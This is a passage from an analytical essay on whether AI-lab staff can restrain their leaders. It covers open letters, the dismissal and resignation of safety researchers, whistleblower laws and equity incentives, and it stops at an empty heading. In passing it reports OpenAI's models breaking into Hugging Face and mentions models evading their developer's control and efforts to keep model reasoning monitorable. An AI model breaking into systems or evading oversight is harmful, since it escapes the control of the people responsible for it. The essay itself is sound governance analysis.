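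These comments are evidence that some staff will criticise their industry, and occasionally their employer, under their own names while the leadership is sympathetic. This is weaker than defying a leader, but it could make defiance easier later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge", and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone can see that everyone else wants to slow down. They meant coordination between companies and countries, but the same knowledge would be useful inside a lab. An employee who thought the leadership was racing ahead recklessly could now look up which colleagues might agree. In Granovetter's terms, that could bring people who would never have gone first past their thresholds.

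### The same letter at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day the letter appeared. He wrote that he was surprised that many of the people developing AI talk so much of "doom", and he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Huxiu, which quotes a version from The Wall Street Journal, treats the essay as a rebuttal of the letter. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had just signed the letter, commenting that society might not be ready for the rate of progress.

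The disagreement was real but less direct than that suggests. The quoted passages don't mention the letter, and its signers had not asked for power to be concentrated anywhere. One of them, Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, signed because he wanted a way to coordinate that did not let "one actor own the future". ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. Better evidence of Zuckerberg's position came later. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out that he did not join Altman, Amodei and Musk when they all called for pacing in September.

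Sixty-two people at Meta had signed by the evening of 28 July, including Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk. About a quarter of those who gave their names had jobs in safety, security or related work, and the others included data engineers, a network engineer and a content producer. Meta's staff do not seem to have thought that signing was dangerous, since at least 52 of the 62 (84%) gave their names in akrolsmir's copy, compared with 76% of signers across all companies.

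That supports the hopeful reading of staff, because senior people at Meta openly signed a letter their chief executive evidently disliked. But Zuckerberg's essay came out on the same day, so most of them had probably signed before they could read it. They were also asking Washington to act, and nothing in the letter would have obliged Meta to change its plans. Sixty-two is a tiny number for a company with tens of thousands of employees, even if most of them have nothing to do with building AI models.

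Among the four companies with the most signers, staff did sign more where leaders had received the idea more warmly. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, divided each company's signature count on the evening of 28 July by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. The Meta figure below is from akrolsmir's slightly earlier copy.

| Employer | Signers | Share of LinkedIn headcount | Position of the leadership |
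|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Chief executive signed and company endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Company endorsed the letter and helped to shape its wording |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | No immediate comment, but DeepMind's head had proposed an international standards body |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | No comment, and chief executive published an essay against "doom" |

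Four companies are too few to establish that staff speak up in proportion to their leaders' approval, and the companies attract different people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the lab has kept hiring people who disagreed with their previous employers. Daniel Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter, and Todor Markov, who joined the 2025 court brief, both used to work at OpenAI and signed in July 2026 as Anthropic employees. A lab with many such people would have produced many signatures without any encouragement from Amodei. xAI also fits the theory poorly. Mowshowitz noticed that it was conspicuously missing from the list, yet Musk called for pacing two months later.

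### How 350 signatures compare with 738

In Trask's count, 350 of the signatures came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's share of the names was still 29%, as in akrolsmir's copy, about 385 of the 1,324 signers in early August were from the company. That is about half the 738 who signed the 2023 letter, although the company had grown to several times its size since then.

The exact share depends on OpenAI's headcount, which is little disputed for 2023 but uncertain for 2026. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives 770 employees for 2023, up from 375 that February. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Information's organisation chart of OpenAI still gave roughly 4,500 in mid-July, though that may be the March figure repeated. If OpenAI had hired steadily towards its target,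 it would have had about 6,100 people by the end of July. LinkedIn's count was 10,473, which is probably too high because anyone can list a company as their employer.

The 350 signatures are therefore 7.8% of the staff by the lowest headcount, about 5.7% by the interpolated one and 3.3% by LinkedIn's. Anthropic's share varies just as much with the headcount used. Huxiu put it at about one employee in four, which implies a workforce of little more than 2,000, but Trask found 5,567 employees on LinkedIn. By any plausible headcount, both labs' shares are far below the 96% of 2023.

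The twelvefold or greater difference in signing doesn't measure how much more OpenAI's staff cared about Altman than about the future of AI. In 2023 they feared for their company's survival, and colleagues could ask anyone who didn't sign to explain why. In 2026 there was no deadline and no threat, and employees who agreed with the letter could reasonably leave signing to others. Many of OpenAI's newer employees also work in sales and other jobs far from research.

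The July figures give a rough idea of how many people sign an open letter when their bosses approve of it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, it was probably between one in thirty and one in four. By comparison, the Maven petition's 5% is much more impressive than it first appears, because Google's employees reached a similar share while opposing their managers. Since most people don't sign open letters, we can also infer very little from a low count on a letter against the leadership about how many employees privately side with the leaders.

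### What staff have been willing to defend

| Letter | Signers | Rough share of staff | Against their own chief executive? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2018 | About 4,000 | Under 5% of Alphabet | Yes | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI letter, November 2023 | 738 | 96% | No, for him and against the board | Altman returned |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | Nearly 200 | About 5% of DeepMind | Yes | Military contracts continued |
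| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, five of them current staff | Under 1% | Yes | OpenAI had already dropped some restrictions |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | More than 100, current and former | Unknown | Yes at OpenAI, Google and Meta; no at Anthropic and xAI | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Court brief, April 2025 | 12, all former | None | They no longer worked for him | Nonprofit kept formal control |
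| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 15 current staff at three labs | Under 1% | Yes | No ban |
| Support for Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 300 at Google and 60 at OpenAI | About 0.2% and 1% | Unclear | OpenAI made its own deal |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600 | About 0.3% of Alphabet | Yes | Google was still negotiating in late April |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,324 by early August | 2% to 10% on LinkedIn figures | Only at Meta | Two labs endorsed it |

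Since the start of 2024, staff at AI companies have publicly opposed their leaders about twice a year. That is more often than a pessimistic view of staff would predict, since it expects dissent to come from isolated individuals. But no letter against a leader was clearly signed by more than 5% of the workforce, and most had far fewer signatures. Only the Project Maven letter clearly changed the leadership's decision. In 2023, nearly all OpenAI employees sided with Sam Altman against the board, and they got what they wanted in two days.

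Employees' petitions and open letters have mostly been about what customers, above all the military, may do with their company's technology, and about laws that would bind the whole industry. Few have been about who controls the company or whether its leaders keep to its rules. The closest current staff have come to jointly defending an internal rule is the DeepMind letter of 2024, whose signers could point to a published principle and a contract they thought broke it. On the public record, no group of current employees at a frontier lab has jointly defended a board against the leadership, and the one time a large group took a position on a board, it demanded that the directors resign.

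OpenAI employees may have missed an opportunity in July 2026 to hold Altman to the company's own safety policy. Several outside safety experts believed that the Hugging Face breach could have crossed the policy's "critical" threshold, Nolan reports, and OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls. The company had not confirmed whether the threshold had been met. Hundreds of employees were worried enough that week to sign a letter. They could have asked Altman to say whether the breach met the threshold and to apply the policy, but they addressed the letter to Washington. Altman had already said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, so a petition to him might have seemed pointless, and some employees may have pressed the matter internally.

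The biggest gap in this record is private pressure. There is no letter to find when a leader drops a plan after a few senior researchers object, or when a manager persuades people to abandon a petition. Secrecy is one reason open letters seldom concern broken rules. Hundreds of people can judge a military contract from a newspaper report, but usually only a handful know that a model skipped a review or that an executive misled the board. They can't ask 500 colleagues to sign without telling them something the company regards as secret, so anyone who wants to act generally starts alone.

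## What happens to individual dissenters, and what protects them

One employee can trigger a check on a lab's leaders by taking evidence to someone with the power to act on it, as Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI in 2023. But Murati was the chief technology officer and Sutskever sat on the board, and most people who see leaders break a rule hold no such position. Before speaking up, they can consider how the company has treated colleagues who objected and whether any law would protect them.

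### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

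OpenAI first said that the three fired safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). It later added that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In a public post, the company called the matter a breach of trust and denied that it had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

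Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He does not deny frequent contact with METR, which he describes as his job. The letter adds that nobody had run such an investigation before and that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during it. If so, the policies were less clear than OpenAI has claimed, but Korbak may also have had no written permission to cite.

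Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, so overseers can read it. Researchers fear that newer designs will make this reasoning less informative or remove it. Balesni says that he coordinated the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In his exit call, OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He did share documents, so the dispute seems to be over whether they were still sensitive after his edits, and who was entitled to decide.

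Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

All three also denied leaking material for an article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, which they said had damaged their efforts on monitorability. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised that allegation with them.

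The researchers' account is more specific than the company's, and parts of it should be easy to check, because a request to IT and a message to an executive leave records, which OpenAI has. OpenAI's silence about those records proves little, since employers have legal reasons to say as little as possible about a dismissal. Three days after the letter, Bot Mutiny found no sign that anyone outside the company had reviewed either account.

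Balesni believes that the stated reasons were a pretext and that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their support for slowing AI down cannot have been enough by itself to get them fired. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the signers included the company's chief scientist and chief research officer. A more plausible version of Balesni's suspicion is that the leadership, in response to a damaging leak, wanted to stop safety staff from talking freely to outsiders. The two sides could then be describing much the same conduct, which the researchers see as a safety mechanism and the company sees as mishandling. This is a guess, and it explains Wang's dismissal less well than the other two.

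### Both sides appealed to the rules

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's formal overseers: the Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on releasing models; the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews assessments of dangerous capabilities; and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. It also asked the company to specify how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

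OpenAI relied on its rules about information. Those rules serve a purpose, because a lab whose staff share documents freely will struggle to protect its models from theft. But the leadership decides when to enforce them. A chief executive who wanted to stop outsiders from learning something could do so without breaking any rule, by strictly applying one that everyone had been interpreting loosely and starting with the people who talked to outsiders most.

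No public reply from any of the three bodies appeared in the days after the letter, but management did respond. NPR reported that on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the researchers published, OpenAI circulated a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. Managers had evidently seen the letter by then. Agreeing required little of them, because the recommendations mostly asked OpenAI to do things it had already promised. The Safety and Security Committee could help more by reading the investigation file itself and telling staff whether the dismissals were justified.

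Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand and warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next. The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 to support Altman. This time, no joint letter from employees came to light that week, but Forlini describes continuing controversy inside the company.

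The contrast between this quiet and the 738 signatures of 2023 is weak evidence that employees will defend a chief executive but not a colleague. Losing three researchers did not threaten OpenAI's survival or anybody's shares, and staff could not tell who was right. The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They are well placed to have heard this, although the claim also strengthens their case.

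### A memo to the board in 2024

OpenAI had made a similar accusation before. In April 2024, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported that the company had dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner, who had not signed the staff letter of November 2023, gave his own account in a podcast two months later.

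Aschenbrenner says the trouble began when he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak and shared it with members of the board. Human resources then gave him a formal warning, Transformer reported. He later sent outside researchers a document in which OpenAI said it had found sensitive information, though he denies that it contained any. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

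The memo matters more than the disputed document to whether staff can restrain a leader, because Aschenbrenner used it to take a concern about the company's conduct to the board, which had legal authority over the chief executive. If he is right about why he was warned, OpenAI's management was punishing him for informing the board, and a board can't supervise management if it hears from staff only with management's permission. But the only evidence for the motive is his own recollection, which the company disputes.

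In both the 2024 and 2026 dismissals, safety researchers had contact with outsiders, OpenAI accused them of mishandling information, and they replied that the material was harmless. OpenAI may be using its confidentiality rules to remove troublesome people, or safety researchers may just break those rules more often than other staff because they depend on outside experts for criticism. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many other employees shared similar documents and kept their jobs. Almost everything at a lab is confidential, so a manager who looks for a violation by a particular person will probably find one.

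In early 2026 OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Outsiders cannot tell whether her opposition contributed to the firing.

### Leaving in protest

Far more dissenters have resigned from OpenAI than have been fired. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-head of the team researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned that spring, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left by August.

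Some dissenters complained more about limits on what they could say than about particular decisions. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. His own worries about the company's culture predated the attempt to remove Altman. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 and complained of increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. He also thanked Altman for commenting on drafts of his farewell post, Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage may have been on good terms with the leadership, or careful to stay on them, but in either case showing the chief executive a draft is very different from taking a memo to the board.

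In another wave of resignations in February 2026, at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly announced their departures within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that the world was in danger. A researcher at OpenAI quit because she feared that the company's planned advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people.

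Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted the most attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the last four months at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he accused both companies, in a series of posts, of racing to build AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

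News reports call Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not allege that Anthropic had broken a rule. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would later lead it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His complaint was therefore about what the labs were doing openly, so he needed no secret documents to make it, and no compliance department could have resolved it.

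Coxon probably meant it. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, whose value his accusations could only hurt. His former colleagues did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

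On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. ABC News reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) that other former employees of the large labs also described a reckless culture. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives only after the council warned that it could subpoena them. So former staff and a council with subpoena power together made the labs answer questions in public, which neither would easily have managed alone.

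Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, as *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out. Amodei also argued that a slowdown of even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed within days that development needed to slow. Coxon had helped change what the leaders of three companies were willing to say, but none of them had made a commitment that staff could later hold him to.

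### Who is left afterwards

Publicly known dissenters at AI labs mostly resign, and some lose their jobs. Few are known to have reported a specific breach to anyone with authority over the leadership. Aschenbrenner did so inside OpenAI. In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's restrictive agreements with staff, The Washington Post reported.

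That record is skewed because successful internal reports and successful refusals seldom become public, and dismissals are most visible when the dismissed person is willing to fight in public. The real proportions could be quite different.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people leaving an organisation ("exit") can weaken protest from inside it ("voice"), because those who care most about its quality may leave first. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, 60 of whom would refuse to help leaders evade a rule. If 30% of the refusers leave in frustration each year, and 10% of the others leave, about 29 of the remaining 143 staff will be refusers after two years. Their share will have fallen from 30% to about 21% without anyone changing their mind. New recruits could restore the balance, but the leadership chooses whom to hire.

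Departures can also encourage remaining staff to speak up. Hubinger spoke only after Coxon had, and Fortune noted that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with the resignation posts. In Kuran's terms, one person's honesty made it easier for others to say what they privately thought. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei agreed with much of what they said. It would be stronger if staff had spoken as freely about something he wanted to keep quiet.

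Dissenters who leave one lab can also stay in the industry. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic soon after resigning. This may do some good overall, but the lab that treats its critics worst will end up with the fewest of them, and leaders attempting a power grab would meet the least resistance there.

### What the law protects

Coxon needed little legal protection because he had already resigned and revealed no secrets. An employee who wants to stay, or who has documents, needs much more.

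California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak would probably have qualified, but an engineer who runs the computing cluster or a lawyer who sees the chief executive override the board probably would not. Protected employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a fellow safety employee with power to investigate. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

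The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

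An insider power grab fits this definition badly. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to obey one person, that model would be under close human supervision, and the company could argue that the model had not evaded its developer's control.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a belief that the company has violated SB 53 itself, and this protection may prove more useful. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially misleading statements about their compliance. This turns one kind of voluntary company rule into a legal duty, so an employee who learns that leaders skipped a test promised in the framework can report it without showing that anyone is in danger. These developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and inform their officers and directors of the reports at least every quarter, leaving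 out anyone whom a report accuses. This is close to what the Right to Warn letter proposed in 2024, and it gives directors a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

SB 53 would have given the three researchers little protection if they were really dismissed for their contact with outsiders. METR is not a government authority, and it had no authority over them. The law does not protect an employee who tells an independent evaluator about a problem, even if the employee has excellent reasons for doing so and the evaluator may understand the problem better than the attorney general's office would. Balesni's discussions with directors could be protected if he was warning them about a danger the law recognises. Aschenbrenner's memo also went to directors, and a similar memo today would have a fair claim to protection if its author worked on safety and the weakness it described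 was serious enough.

European Union law protects more people. The AI Act relies on a general 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. The European AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The directive's protection against retaliation was extended to reports of AI Act breaches in August 2026. Workers can report internally or go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

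The AI Act also has a much broader definition than SB 53 of the dangers that providers of the most capable models must reduce. These include serious harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which could plausibly cover a model built to serve one person's ambitions. But European law leaves two large gaps. The AI Act mainly governs models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that a lab keeps for its own use, which is the most likely tool for a power grab. And most employees of the leading labs work in the United States, so a researcher dismissed in San Francisco probably could not get the job back by invoking a European directive.

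The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would fill part of the gap in protection. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. They could report to regulators, members of Congress or their own superiors, and remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Aschenbrenner's security memo is almost exactly the kind of report the bill describes. But the bill has not become law, and ABC News described Congress in October 2026 as inactive on AI.

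The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of publicly listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. OpenAI's employees would gain this protection if the company goes ahead with a listing.

### Company policies and breaches of the charter

The labs also promise protections of their own. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, which had threatened departing employees' vested equity. The policy lets staff report suspected violations of law or company policy, including through an anonymous hotline, and commits OpenAI not to retaliate. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and complaints about that officer go to the board. Google's code of conduct, which applies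 to Google DeepMind, forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code.

These policies are the only protections that clearly cover rules with no legal force. They are also the weakest, because the company decides whether it has kept its own promise. OpenAI's leadership says it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns, but nobody in the October dispute could ask an independent party to decide whether that was true.

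| Protection | Who | What they may report | To whom | Does it cover breaking a charter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Defined catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, safety colleagues able to investigate | Only if the breach also violates SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Workers in a broad sense, including former ones | Breaches of the AI Act | Company channel, AI Office, national authorities; sometimes the public | Only if the breach also violates the Act |
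| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Federal violations, security weaknesses, serious dangers | Regulators, Congress, superiors | Only if it creates such a danger |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors | If leaders misled investors about it |
| Company policies | Staff | Breaches of law or company rules | Company channels, sometimes the board | Often, but the company enforces it |

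A leader can break a company's charter without committing an offence. If Anthropic's chief executive ignored an instruction from directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the directors could dismiss him or go to court. But the instruction is not a law, so an employee who revealed that he had ignored it might have no protection. OpenAI's published Charter is a statement of principles that no regulator enforces.

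A good lawyer could connect many serious breaches of a charter to some law, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of state or federal law. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, holds its assets for a charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if its directors abandon that purpose. Anthropic has described its trust to investors, and concealing that the founders had sidestepped the trust could mislead those investors. But employees have to make the connection to a law before reporting, usually without being able to show the documents to anyone. Many would keep quiet because they would lose the protection if a court later found their belief unreasonable.

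### Whether protection is enough

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the best-known study of the subject, suggests that employees often expose corporate misconduct, even though they usually suffer serious consequences for it. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases mainly from shareholder lawsuits, discarded those that looked frivolous, and traced who had first revealed each fraud.

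Employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes looking for fraud. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. The paper concludes that it is more surprising that any employees speak up than that most stay silent.

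Money made a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry can often claim this reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is so wide that the rewards probably account for a good part of it.

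For AI labs this is moderately encouraging. A company with thousands of employees needs only one to come forward, and employees exposed roughly one in six known frauds. However, the sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed. If as many again stayed hidden, employees would have exposed about 8% of the total. Fraud is also a crime that most people recognise, and prosecutors and shareholders are eager to hear about it. An employee who watches a chief executive slowly take over the board's decisions has none of those advantages.

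New York City's council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays after a reported violation. Under a cap like SB 53's, which limits penalties to $1 million per violation, a quarter of the fine would be at most $250,000, less than many researchers at the labs earn in a year. Securities law offers larger rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, and penalties against a company as large as Anthropic could run to hundreds of millions. Rewards that large might tempt some people to wait until a small problem became an expensive one, or to bypass a board that would have dealt with it sooner. Sharing fines also wouldn't reward staff who report a leader for breaking a charter without breaking any law, because the company wouldn't be fined.

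## What equity does to staff incentives

Frontier labs pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, so an employee who exposes a leader's misconduct may reduce the value of their own savings. This could give staff a reason to keep quiet. Accounting researchers have looked for this effect at hundreds of ordinary companies.

### Stock options and silence about fraud

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studies the stock options that companies grant to employees below top management. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and bad news can hurt its holder much more than it hurts a shareholder. Suppose an employee may pay $40 for a share that trades at $50. If a scandal cuts the share price by a fifth, to $40, a shareholder loses a fifth of their money, but the option holder loses the entire $10 gain.

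The sample was 784 shareholder lawsuits accusing 663 companies of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. Call and colleagues compared each company's option grants during the alleged misreporting with those of similar companies and with its own grants in other years. They then split the accused companies into those that had faced a whistleblower's allegations and those that had not.

The accused companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of all shares, against 1.62% at similar companies. Fortune (2017) reported that these grants rose 14% during the alleged misreporting and fell 32% afterwards. Companies that avoided a whistleblower had used options 78% more heavily than those that did not, according to Posner (2016). Call and colleagues read this pattern as consistent with managers using options to discourage employees from blowing the whistle.

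Other explanations are possible. A company that exaggerates its profits has an inflated share price, which makes options a cheap way to pay people, so grants could rise during a fraud without any intent to keep staff quiet. Whistleblowing may also end a fraud early, leaving less time for options to accumulate, so fewer options could be a result of it. The lawsuits cover only misconduct that somebody eventually noticed. Sloan, in a published discussion of the paper, finds the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", and wants to know more about what the employees were thinking.

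A later study addresses two of the alternative explanations, though for a different kind of behaviour. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies manage their earnings more after they increase ordinary employees' options, and that neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the increase. The companies did this through real business decisions, such as postponing spending to improve this year's profit, rather than by adjusting their accounts. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), the researchers suggest that monitors pay more attention to a company's financial reports when its staff receive a lot of equity.

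This supports the idea that shares make ordinary employees more willing to make a company's results look better, but it doesn't test whether they stay silent about fraud. Call and colleagues also couldn't see which options had vested, meaning employees had already earned them. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a 2020 study, points out this gap and explains why theory predicts effects in both directions. Long-term owners should want to stop a fraud before it grows, whereas someone about to sell would prefer the news to come out later. The study cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which managers were less willing to report wrongdoing when they held stock they were free to sell.

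These results don't apply directly to AI labs. News of accounting fraud lowers a share price because investors learn that the profits were false. If a chief executive skips a safety review that the charter requires, investors may not care, and some may be pleased that the product shipped sooner. An employee could report the breach without losing much, unless the report led to the dismissal of a leader whom investors valued. An insider power grab is more like fraud, because governments and customers would probably react badly to the news. The employees with the most shares would therefore have the most to lose by revealing it.

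### Profit units and the sale in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's employees held profit participation units, which are rights to a share of the company's future profits, rather than ordinary shares. Sherwood News explains that outside investors had a similar arrangement, in which they put money into a for-profit subsidiary in exchange for a claim on its profits. Employees could not sell their units in the first two years, and the units' value was capped at ten times the original amount. A new recruit with units worth $2 million could therefore receive at most $20 million for them. OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025.

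Most staff could sell their units only through a tender offer, because the units weren't listed on a stock exchange. In *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, Victor and Woo describe an early 2023 tender offer that valued the company at roughly $27 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that by October, OpenAI was negotiating another at $86 billion. A holding worth $630,000 at the first price would be worth about $2 million at the second, less than a year later.

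The second sale was still pending when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that it was going ahead again as soon as he returned. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. If current employees alone had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each.

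Many employees may not have been able to sell anything, however. OpenAI's workforce had more than doubled since February, so more than half of its employees had been there for nine months or less. If the company applied its two-year rule to this sale, neither they nor anyone who joined in 2022 could have taken part. Yet nearly all the staff signed the letter. Under that rule, most signers cannot have been protecting immediate cash, though newer employees still had reason to care about the price of their units.

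### Exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

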